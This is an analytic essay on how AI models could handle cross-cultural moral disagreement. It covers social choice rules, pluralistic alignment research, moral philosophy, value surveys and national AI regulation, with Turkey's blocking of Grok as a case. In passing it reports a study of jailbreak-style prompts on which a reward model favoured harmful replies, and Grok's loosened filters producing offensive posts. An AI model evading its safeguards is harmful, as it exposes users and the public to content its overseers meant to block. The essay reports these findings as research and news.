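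Sen's theorem is that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and let at least two people each decide one private matter. It doesn't need Arrow's fourth condition or a complete ranking.

Personal freedom is still possible under the theorem. A model that writes the text for the critic and leaves the believer alone protects both people's choices and ignores only a wish they share. Many liberals would accept that, because the wish depends on what each wants the other to read. The paradox arises only when people have such wishes, which are common in disputes over blasphemy. Giving each user a personal model doesn't settle whether the critic's reading is private, because a believer may think the satire injures the Prophet's followers wherever anyone reads it.

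### Other ways to combine preferences

Most replies to these theorems propose different rules. We can compare those rules using the earlier example of raters who split 70:30. In this version, each person values their preferred answer at 1 and the opposing one at 0, and there is also a compromise, C, that everyone values at 0.6.

| Rule | What the model answers | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Average | Value judgment |
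|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | Gains to many can outweigh a total loss to a few |
| Follow a random rater | A 70%, B 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 | Everyone deserves an equal chance to decide |
| Bargaining | C 75%, A 25% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.63 | Nobody should end up with almost nothing |
| Protect the worst-off group | Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The worst-off group comes first, however small |

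The bargaining rule maximises the product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. The product is zero if even one person gets nothing, so the rule avoids leaving anyone out, but larger groups still have more influence. In this example, the majority does as well as it would if the model followed a random rater, and the minority does better. The result depends on where each person's zero is set, though. A believer who thinks any published satire is so harmful that having no assistant would be better would set zero somewhere else, and the bargain would change.

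To apply the rule that protects the worst-off group, someone has to decide which groups count. Dividing people by country protects the worst-served country, while dividing them by religion might protect Christians in Pakistan, whose preferences a national average would hide. The rule can also give a very small group with unusual demands a lot of power over everyone else's answers.

Both rules need better data than developers usually collect. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps that detest each other's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can't distinguish these cases from single comparisons, and that a compromise would help much only in the second case.

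Siththaranjan and colleagues found a partial substitute that doesn't require knowing who the raters are. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where raters disagree, and the developer can choose answers by the low end of the range. They tested it on ratings that mixed two goals, helpfulness and avoiding harm. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. On a moral dispute, choosing by the low end would favour replies that nobody strongly dislikes, which is again a choice to favour compromise.

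Another approach is deliberation, in which people discuss a question before anyone counts their preferences. Halpern and colleagues mention AI mediators that help groups find shared positions. Discussion might produce a compromise like C that nobody had thought of, or remove a circle of preferences. This approach relies on the value judgment that people's views after a discussion should count for more than their initial views, and the organisers also have to decide who takes part.

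### Tests on real preferences

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) applied several rules to people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and model answers. Following a randomly chosen person respects unanimity, and nobody can gain by lying, because a lie only matters if the liar is chosen, and then it hurts them. But this rule lowers average welfare. In the table above, following a random rater gives an average of 0.58 instead of 0.70.

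They also show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, with protection of the worst-off as a special case. A developer could start with no limit, then add one and tighten it gradually, calculating how much each step reduces everyone else's welfare. The mathematics doesn't determine where to stop. It also assumes that a fixed list of features captures everything people care about in an answer.

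In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model answer different groups differently. Their method learns from one comparison per person and handles people who belong to several groups at once, such as women and Egyptians. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, comparing each group's welfare with what it would get from the best single mix of coffees for that group. The worst-served group got roughly 93% of that benchmark (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28).

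If the members of a group share a favourite, the method's distortion for that group can approach 1, so much of the seemingly unavoidable loss comes from giving everybody the same answer. But coffee is an easy case because nobody minds what a stranger drinks, whereas the believer and the critic each care what answer the model gives the other. And the Egyptian woman who wants to stand for parliament would benefit only if the developer had defined a group of people who share her views.

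### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can also respond to disagreement without combining preferences into one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By that definition, the view that men make better political leaders is reasonable in Egypt, where most people agree. In Germany, where few do, whether it is reasonable depends on what share counts as significant. For a worldwide assistant, someone also has to choose which population to consider. Developers may also exclude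 some answers for safety. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is a risk in including too much as well, because the model could present a weak position as the equal of a strong one.

Steerable pluralism is the steerability discussed earlier. Someone has to decide which viewpoints to allow, as in the example of the brother's speech against his sister's candidacy.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. In the 70:30 example it would give A 70% of the time, as preference training does with β = 1 and a reference model that favors neither answer. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard post-training reduces this kind of pluralism, as a low β would, and fine-tuning on survey answers also made models' answers less varied. Proportional answers are useful for simulating a survey but are a strange way to give advice, since two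 people who ask whether a law is just could get opposite verdicts by chance.

*VITAL* (2025) tested all three forms on health questions. Ordinary prompting was consistently better at covering the relevant values in one reply than Modular Pluralism, which uses separate community models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives. Developers can therefore already pursue the Overton form without a complex system, and it may be the best default for many disputed questions. But it treats the question as open, which both the Pakistani and the New Zealander in the blasphemy example reject.

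People could vote on which rule or form of pluralism to use. In the 70:30 example, though, the majority does best under the rule that always gives A, and the minority under the one that protects the worst-off group. A simple majority vote would choose the majority's rule, and any other way of counting the votes would need its own justification.

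## Could the human disagreements themselves be resolved?

Any way of counting votes takes people's preferences as they are, but people change their minds. If the Pakistani and the New Zealander came to agree about blasphemy, nobody would need a rule for combining their views. How likely they are to agree depends on why they disagree. If the disagreement comes mostly from mistaken beliefs about facts, capable models could reduce it by correcting those mistakes, without overruling anyone's values.

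### What facts can settle

Disputes over policy usually mix predictions with values. Opponents of quotas for women in politics, for example, often predict that quotas will produce weak leaders, and evidence can test that. India reserved the post of village council chief for women in randomly chosen villages. A 2009 study of West Bengal by the economist Lori Beaman and four colleagues found that men who had lived under a woman chief no longer rated women leaders as less effective than men who performed identically, and that women won more council seats in later elections. But villagers still said they preferred male leaders, so that preference didn't depend on the belief about women's effectiveness that experience had corrected.

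Evidence on whether blasphemy laws prevent riots or provoke mobs would also change only some minds. Supporters who think the insult is wrong in itself would still support the laws. Even if the laws did prevent riots, the New Zealander could object to jailing a speaker over other people's threats of violence. To find out how many minds would change, researchers could ask people about the law, show them the evidence and ask again.

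Some moral disputes rest on questions of fact that no amount of data will settle. One such question is whether God spoke to Muhammad. Someone who changed their mind about that might well change their mind about blasphemy too.

### Brandt's birds

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to know whether people who agreed on the facts could still disagree morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his study of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, published in 1954. Hopi children sometimes tied a string to a bird and played with it so roughly that it seldom lived long, and one Hopi informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that an afterlife rewards them for suffering, but the Hopi he interviewed believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans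 had a "basic difference of attitude".

Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objected in 1997 that an act's meaning depends on its cultural setting, so an outsider can't be sure that both sides are judging the same thing. The objection applies well to blasphemy, because a cartoon that a New Zealander sees as a joke may cause a believer the kind of injury that Mahmood described. A model that explained each view to the other side might end some disputes. But the New Zealander could fully understand the injury and still oppose prison for the cartoonist. According to the encyclopedia, if cultures were that hard to compare, nobody could claim that they fundamentally agree, either.

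The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich looked for a case within the United States, where misunderstanding is less likely. They used research on white men in the American South by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that a "culture of honor" there makes violence a more acceptable response to an insult. In one experiment, a stranger bumped into students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85% in the southerners and 35% in the northerners. In another, employers received a job enquiry from a fictional man who had killed someone in a fight, after the victim boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones, but the two groups showed no such difference when the man's crime was car theft.

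Doris and his colleagues argue that no missing fact explains this, since people in both regions would agree that the boast was an insult. Self-interest doesn't explain it either, because the southern employers were excusing a stranger.

Critics have two main replies. The first, from Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, is that northerners and southerners differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence. They prefer evidence from Mexico, where rural Maya judged harm caused by action to be no worse than the same harm caused by inaction, while nearby urban Maya judged it substantially worse. The second reply is that neither group had thought the matter through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the southern evidence doesn't show that the difference would survive careful, systematic reflection. Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement,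 and Moral Psychology* also disputes the conclusions Doris and his colleagues draw from such studies. Some disagreements would probably persist even if people agreed on the facts, but nobody can yet say what share.

### Would wiser people agree?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Many expect people to converge on these truths as they learn more and reason better. The realist Richard Boyd wrote that agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate "almost all" of the moral disagreement that arises in ordinary life. Realists also attribute moral disagreement to self-interest, prejudice and lack of imagination.

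Moral philosophers still disagree, though they have time to reflect and know one another's arguments, which is an obvious difficulty for the hope that moral views will converge. Derek Parfit answered that people have pursued ethics free of religious constraint for only a short time, so it is too early to give up. Robson (2022) adds that cultures would disagree for now even if ideal reasoners wouldn't, partly because groups differ in their moral development. These replies leave convergence possible, but they also make it hard to test, since a realist can attribute almost any present disagreement to immaturity.

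In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky based a proposal called "coherent extrapolated volition" on a similar hope. An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and act where those wishes agree. The method needs those wishes to coincide, but it doesn't need moral truths that are independent of people. If the Pakistani and the New Zealander still disagreed about blasphemy under those conditions, it would give no answer.

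The result would also depend on what counts as an improvement. Suppose a devout man would lose his faith if he thought a thousand times faster. An atheist might call that correcting an error, while the man himself might call it losing what he most values. The AI's designers would have to decide whose description to use. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods treat people's actual disagreements as noise to filter out, and that imposing the result could become coercive.

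Not every realist expects convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* quote Russ Shafer-Landau's view that disagreement "poses no threat to realism of any stripe", and Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, also argues that it doesn't undermine moral truths. If they are right, either the New Zealander or the Pakistani could be correct about blasphemy and never persuade the other. A structural difference can therefore persist even if there is a right answer, and expecting it to persist doesn't require relativism.

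A moral realist would say that a model's default answer should give its best judgment of what is true and how confident it is. It is hard to know when to trust that judgment, however. Engineers can check a model's mathematical proof step by step, but to check its verdict on a blasphemy law they would have to rely on moral judgments that one side disputes.

### Are values converging?

Realists who expect values to converge can look for evidence in surveys. Inglehart and Welzel, who drew the cultural map, argue that as people become richer and more secure, they care less about obedience and survival and more about choosing how to live. If so, values should grow more alike as poor countries catch up.

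So far, the World Values Survey mostly shows countries' values moving further apart. It has data from at least two rounds for 76 countries, covering 406,185 people between 1981 and 2022, and 40 questions about values appeared in every round. For 27 of them, the standard deviation of the countries' average answers, a simple measure of how far apart they are, tended to rise over time. From the first round to the last, the standard deviation grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience.

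The share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Other countries changed in the same direction but at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap between them grew by half, even though average incomes in both had roughly doubled from about the same level.

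Rich Western countries account for most of the divergence, which has slowed since the early rounds, and neighbouring countries have become more alike. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, is also consistent with countries moving in the same direction at different speeds. The slower countries may eventually catch up, but they haven't after forty years of growth and global media.

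The case for convergence is stronger over centuries. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal in every country. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the best explanation for the long shift toward liberal values is that people discovered moral truths. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the history makes more sense if there are no such truths.

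Neither trend shows whose values are right. Countries may converge because they trade, conquer one another or watch the same films, and they may diverge because some recognise an injustice sooner. A trend is evidence of moral truth only if whatever drives it tends to favour true beliefs, and realists and their opponents dispute whether it does. AI could make trends even harder to interpret. If assistants gave the same default answers everywhere and opinion gradually followed, the resulting agreement would show the assistants' influence, but not that their answers were correct.

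### Right according to whom?

Relativists deny that a single moral standard applies to everyone. Harman (1978), in *What is Moral Relativism?*, compares calling an act wrong with calling a man tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and asking whether he is tall makes no sense without some comparison in mind. On his view, an act is likewise wrong only in relation to some set of moral demands.

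Harman argues from two premises. First, a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, bad reasoning or some other nonmoral defect. Second, two people without any such defect can accept different demands "all the way down". It follows that different basic demands can apply to different people. In Harman's example, which draws on Brandt's study, a ban on causing animals needless suffering may apply to a typical middle-class American but not to a typical Hopi.

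The standard objection to relativism is that it explains away real arguments. If one person says abortion is wrong and another says it isn't, they think they are contradicting each other. But if each is only reporting what follows from her own standards, both may be right and they have nothing to argue about. Harman replies that people who argue usually assume they share the relevant standards. On his view, they really disagree if that assumption is true, but otherwise they are talking past each other and should stop once they notice. David Wong and some other relativists instead treat the conflict as a clash of attitudes. That suits the blasphemy case better, since the Pakistani and the New Zealander can't both get the law they want in the same country, even if their statements don't contradict each other.

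For a relativist, a default answer on whether a law is just should name the standard it applies, much as a careful reply would give separate verdicts under classical Hanafi law and under a human rights treaty. On Harman's account, whether a moral demand applies to a person depends on whether she accepts it, or would accept it if she made no mistake. His relativism therefore doesn't support giving each country its majority's answer. If the Egyptian woman who wants to stand for parliament rejects the demand that she leave politics to men, and no error explains her rejection, that demand doesn't apply to her. Harman accepts that the same reasoning exempts a professional killer from the demand not to kill, if he rejects that demand without any error.

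### Values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of value pluralism, thought liberty, equality, loyalty and other values are all real but can conflict, so even the best choice may sacrifice something important. He also thought people could recognise a distant culture's values as ones a human being might live by, and that some conduct was wrong anywhere, so his view isn't relativism.

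The philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if there is no common unit for measuring them, and options are incomparable if nothing can be said about how they rank. The freedom to mock and the protection of what others hold sacred have no common unit, but people can often still compare options that involve them. For example, delaying a cartoon by one day to prevent a massacre is clearly better than printing it at once.

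In harder cases neither option seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would settle the choice. But someone torn between a society with strong protection for religion and one with unlimited satire might still be torn after learning that the second has slightly better newspapers. Chang calls such options "on a par", which means they can still be compared.

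Pluralists can object when a policy sacrifices one value without gaining anything for another, although critics say that pluralism makes choices between conflicting values arbitrary and leaves nobody able to criticise a bad one. For example, if a fine would protect religious feelings as well as an execution does, the execution could not be justified. A pluralist would therefore want a model's default answer to describe what each option sacrifices and reject those that sacrifice something needlessly. If more than one option remained, the answer should make clear that no single one is correct. Knowing more about both societies would clarify what each option sacrifices but wouldn't necessarily show which is best.

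### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on morality

John Rawls thought that free, reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live, even after careful argument. He called this reasonable pluralism, and looked for political principles that people could accept for different reasons. A Muslim might oppose torture because God gave each person dignity, and an atheist because it causes terrible suffering. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus.

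*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies this idea to AI. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't reliably prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology could amount to domination. The task is therefore to find fair principles for AI that people can accept without first agreeing on which moral theory is true.

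One way to look for shared principles is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and to avoid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, Gabriel suggests they would want opportunities for human control and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

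Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a Sunni in Lahore, a Christian in Lahore or an atheist in Wellington. Since she might be the accused, she would probably reject the death penalty for blasphemy. A believer can object that this result is rigged, because the veil makes him set aside what matters most to him here, his conviction that God forbids the insult. Rawls answers that he sets it aside only when choosing rules for people who don't share it, and may live by it otherwise. That will satisfy believers who already think that shared rules should be acceptable to people of other faiths, but not those who think that God's law should bind everyone. Rawls would call their demand unreasonable, so his consensus is wide partly because it doesn't have to include them.

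On this view, a model's default should rest on principles that people of many faiths could accept and leave deeper questions open. Gabriel warns that agreement on such principles may be shallower than it looks. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed in how they defined and applied these principles. Few of the guidelines came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

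### Human rights as a shared minimum

Gabriel considers human rights the most promising existing consensus, partly because people have defended them on African, Islamic, Western and Confucian grounds. But protections against violence, which have wide support, give an assistant little guidance on most of the questions people ask it. Rights to goods such as health care would guide it more but have less support.

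International agreement is weakest on some of the questions that most divide users of language models. Nearly every state has joined the UN convention on discrimination against women, for example, but Saudi Arabia joined on the condition that Islamic law prevails wherever the two conflict, and Egypt attached a reservation to the article on equality in marriage. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

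Some critics call human rights a Western invention. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Saudi Arabia abstained after objecting to the freedom to change one's religion. But delegates from outside the West helped write and defend the declaration. Hansa Mehta of India got the drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings", and Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, quoted the Quran in defence of the freedom to change religion. In any case, where an idea began doesn't determine whether people elsewhere have good reasons to accept it.

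Human rights doctrine could give a model a defensible default of opposing the execution of blasphemers, although some supporters of Pakistan's blasphemy law would reject that position. The doctrine is much less help in deciding whether the model should write a blasphemous limerick because, as Gabriel notes, it mainly governs how states treat individuals.

### Living with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, doubt that AI developers should seek agreement on values. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people would arrive at a single ethics under good enough conditions. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise, which let people cooperate despite deep disagreements.

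Leibo and colleagues recommend that AI systems take account of their setting and users, that communities shape the systems they use within wider social limits, that systems keep learning from approval and disapproval, and that users, companies and regulators share authority over them. This approach would have no universal default. A joke that suits a comedy-writing tool may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, and they think a single system for every setting will tend to be bland.

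The proposal doesn't depend on proving that moral truth is impossible, which is an advantage over relativism. But Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to by treating even standards of factual evidence as culturally contingent. A model should say that the camps in Xinjiang exist, regardless of the conventions of its users' community. Leibo and colleagues separately accept that information and discussion can resolve some disagreements, and their proposal would be stronger if it relied on the distinction between those disagreements and the rest.

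A greater difficulty is that a stable arrangement can be unfair. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion can keep people behaving as if they agree. In Thailand, where critics of the king have reason to keep quiet, a model that learned from public approval and disapproval would get most of its feedback from supporters of the lèse-majesté law.

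## What happens when each country gets its own rules or its own model?

Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape AI systems, and in practice those communities would often be countries. If Pakistanis and New Zealanders can't agree on an answer about blasphemy, each country could have its own. Governments and companies already arrange this in several ways, some of which leave much more room than others for people who disagree with their government.

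| Arrangement | Who decides | What changes | What a dissenter can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on output | The state | The model or its filters | Use a foreign model, if the state allows it |
| Blocking | A court or ministry | Access, while the model stays the same | Get round the block or ask from abroad |
| Local version of a global product | The company, often after talks with the state | Language, tone and perhaps what the model leaves out | Ask for the other side, if the company's fixed rules protect that |
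| National model | Its funders and developers | Potentially everything | Use a global model as well |

### Rules on what models write

China has the most detailed rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it. The rules don't apply to models never offered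 to the mainland public, so a Chinese company may sell a more outspoken version abroad.

The Core Socialist Values, which the Chinese Communist Party set out in 2012, include democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism and harmony. A developer has to know how officials interpret these values, because the list alone doesn't settle whether a model may say that newspapers should be free to attack the government.

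The "interim" measures are still in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that another 72 services completed registration in March and April 2026. Separate rules for AI services that imitate people took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, an AI digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所), reports that regulators had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign, and that China's planning agency was speeding up work on a full AI law.

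Russia's law is newer and vaguer. President Putin signed it in July 2026, with effect from 1 September. Meduza (2026) lists its principles, which include human rights, security and "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree names those values, including patriotism, a strong family, mercy, collectivism and human rights. If a user asked a model whether to join an anti-war protest, the decree could be quoted in support of either answer.

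The law creates two favoured classes of model, according to Гончарук's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. "Sovereign" models may use only Russian components, while "national" ones may include open foreign components. Both must conform to traditional values. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that only these models can claim state support and run on critical infrastructure. So for now, conforming to these values is mainly a condition for privileges. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the final text as a framework that mostly offers incentives.

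That may change. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* (2026) notes that Russian officials had proposed in April to restrict or ban access to foreign models. Lawmakers, however, left cross-border models to later regulations. In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) expected the first regulations under the law in autumn 2026.

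The stated aim of US policy is to keep ideology out of models. Federal agencies are already barred from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, wants to go beyond government purchases. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its model's answers away from what consumers reasonably expect may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The company may avoid the charge if it is truthful about the model's aims. The FTC took comments until 31 July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

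Writing for a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) complains that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, while the Oversight Board measured real refusals to criticise repressive governments.

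To call an answer distorted, the FTC needs to know what the undistorted answer would be. That is feasible for questions of fact, which are the proposal's stated concern. But Arnold & Porter expect that any perceived bias could prompt an inquiry, and people disagree about what an undistorted answer to a question of value would be. In the earlier two-country example, a critic could accuse the developer of distortion whether or not it balanced the training text.

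### Grok in Turkey

On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some replies by Grok, the xAI chatbot that also posts publicly on the social network X. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said that Grok had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Such insults are punishable by up to four years in prison. The case rested on about 50 posts, and a minister said that Turkey would block Grok altogether if necessary.

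It hasn't done so. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that X removed some of the 50 posts and hid others only from users in Turkey. Bianet attributes the offensive replies to a temporary loosening of Grok's filters, later reversed. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, but nobody has enforced the order, which didn't cover the separate chatbot built into X.

Other blocks had little to do with insults. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports a count by the monitoring group Expression Interrupted. The count covers February 2025 to August 2026 and evidently leaves out the 50 posts from July. Its earliest case predates the ban that Reuters called Turkey's first. The 12 posts repeated allegations about fake diplomas, stock manipulation, an academic appointment and a deputy minister's relative who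 was said to have got a civil service job without sitting the required exam. Whether the relative sat the exam is a question of fact, so Turks and foreigners don't need different answers. A government that defends blocking as a way to protect the nation's dignity can also use it to hide evidence about its officials.

Blocking did not change the model. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast still wrote the flyers and limericks against Erdogan that the Oversight Board asked for. A bill before the Turkish parliament could change this. According to Mondaq, content providers and AI developers would share a duty to block or remove AI-generated content within six hours if it violates personal rights or endangers public security. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* lists the bill as under deliberation. A developer facing that deadline might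 find it cheaper to train the model to avoid Turkish politics altogether, which would also restrict users abroad. Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, calls this effect "censorship-by-proxy".

### Local versions of global products

A company can also adapt one model to each country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which draws on local curricula. OpenAI wants local versions to respect local laws and reflect local norms. They may change the language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. No version may help with persecution or mass surveillance, or erode people's participation in civic life. If a law forces OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT is to say in that reply what type of information is missing and why.

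Such a notice would help users in Thailand, who would at least know that a joke is missing because of the lèse-majesté law.

The promise about facts doesn't settle how a model should answer the prophet question, because whether an insult should be a crime isn't a factual question. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), models should describe the main views on contested moral questions fairly but say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a death sentence for blasphemy counts as such a violation or as a contested question, and whether a local version for Pakistan may classify it differently. OpenAI's promise to flag omissions also covers only products it offers directly to consumers. A ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI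 model would have to stay within the red lines but wouldn't be bound by that promise.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, varies the model's behaviour by customer rather than by country. It prohibits a few things outright, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and sets many defaults that a business using the model can change. By default, Claude gives balanced information on contested questions and generally keeps its own opinion to itself, though it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. A newspaper in Lahore could therefore have Claude argue for the blasphemy law, and one in Wellington could have it argue against it. Whatever the business wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

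Anthropic also tests for political even-handedness. In results from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 evenly treated 94% of 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides. But the opposing sides were those of American politics, so a model could do well on this test and still treat foreign rulers as unequally as the older Claude Sonnet 4 did.

### Do national models match their own public?

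If global products fit a country badly, it could build its own model, but there is surprisingly little evidence that this brings a model closer to the values of the country's people.

The report most favourable to national models is Герцен's *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, which describes a Russian study in which GigaChat, from the bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT reproduced the domestic context more accurately than foreign models did. The researchers attribute this to post-training in Russia. However, reproducing the context is more like knowing a country than sharing its opinions. The study also found that the language of a question affected the answer more than the choice of model did, which agrees with what Amayuelas and colleagues found in 16 languages. Russians may therefore be able to get much of what they want from a Russian model by asking a foreign one in Russian.

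Jais, the United Arab Emirates' Arabic-focused model, did poorly when Wedgwood and colleagues asked it to forecast opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. None of those countries is in the Gulf, so it may do better in the UAE, but the result shows that "Arab" is too broad a target. Published comparisons of South-East Asian models with national surveys are hard to find. The Indian, Polish and Chinese models discussed earlier didn't match public opinion in their own countries especially well.

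One reason may be that few national models are trained from scratch. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) says that almost all of Russia's major models are based on foreign ones. Yandex has said it built one version of YandexGPT from Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. An industry source quoted by Meduza expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's only as national. Some of Saudi Arabia's first ALLaM models began as Meta's Llama 2. Singapore's SEA-LION models have been based on Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen. The first version of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI was based in turn on a SEA-LION model that had been adapted from an American one.

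A model built this way inherits its base model's knowledge and gaps, its way of splitting text into tokens, and some of its political tendencies. Researchers have measured these inherited political tendencies in only a few cases, such as the altered Qwen models and the Nvidia model that sometimes repeated the Chinese Party line. A Russian national model could in principle pass the traditional-values test and still repeat Beijing's account of Tiananmen. Researchers could check this quickly by asking the model about Tiananmen in Russian.

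Training from scratch avoids that inheritance, but the developer still needs text. Arabic made up less than a third of the first Jais model's training data, and most of the rest was English. A rich state could reduce these technical problems by paying for local text and raters. But Egyptians disagree with one another, and a model that matched their opinions perfectly would still reflect those disagreements.

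### How much local answers gain

One strong argument for letting countries decide is that nobody in Egypt elected OpenAI or Alibaba. Voters can replace a parliament, and parliaments already set different limits on speech. Denmark's, for example, banned the improper treatment of religious texts. A company that overrides such a law because it prefers its own values is governing people who have no say over it.

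Local answers would also suit more people. Suppose a global assistant disagrees with the WVS statement that men make better political leaders than women. Its answer would match 17% of Egyptians and 92% of Germans who gave an opinion, or 54% on average if the two countries count equally. An assistant that agreed in Egypt and disagreed in Germany would match 87% on the same average.

Localisation works best on questions where opinion differs between countries but not within them, and few of the disputes that people take to a chatbot are like that. In Malaysia, for example, switching the default answer from "disagree" to "agree" raises the share of people whose view it matches only from 42% to 58%, and the 42% who disagree lose an answer that suited them.

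The losses can also be much heavier than the gains. An Ahmadi in Pakistan who wants help with a sermon can ask a global model to call him a Muslim. A version that followed Pakistani law would have to refuse, and most Pakistanis would gain very little from the refusal. The Egyptian woman who wants to stand for parliament would lose a source of advice that isn't based on her neighbours' view.

How much dissenters lose depends on whether they can use another model. A national model that competes with global ones gives the majority an option it may prefer without taking options away from anyone. Rules enforced by blocking noncompliant models do take options away. China's Article 20 is therefore a bigger threat to dissenters than anything in the Russian law so far. For the same reason, Russia's rules on foreign models, when they come, will matter more than its list of traditional values.

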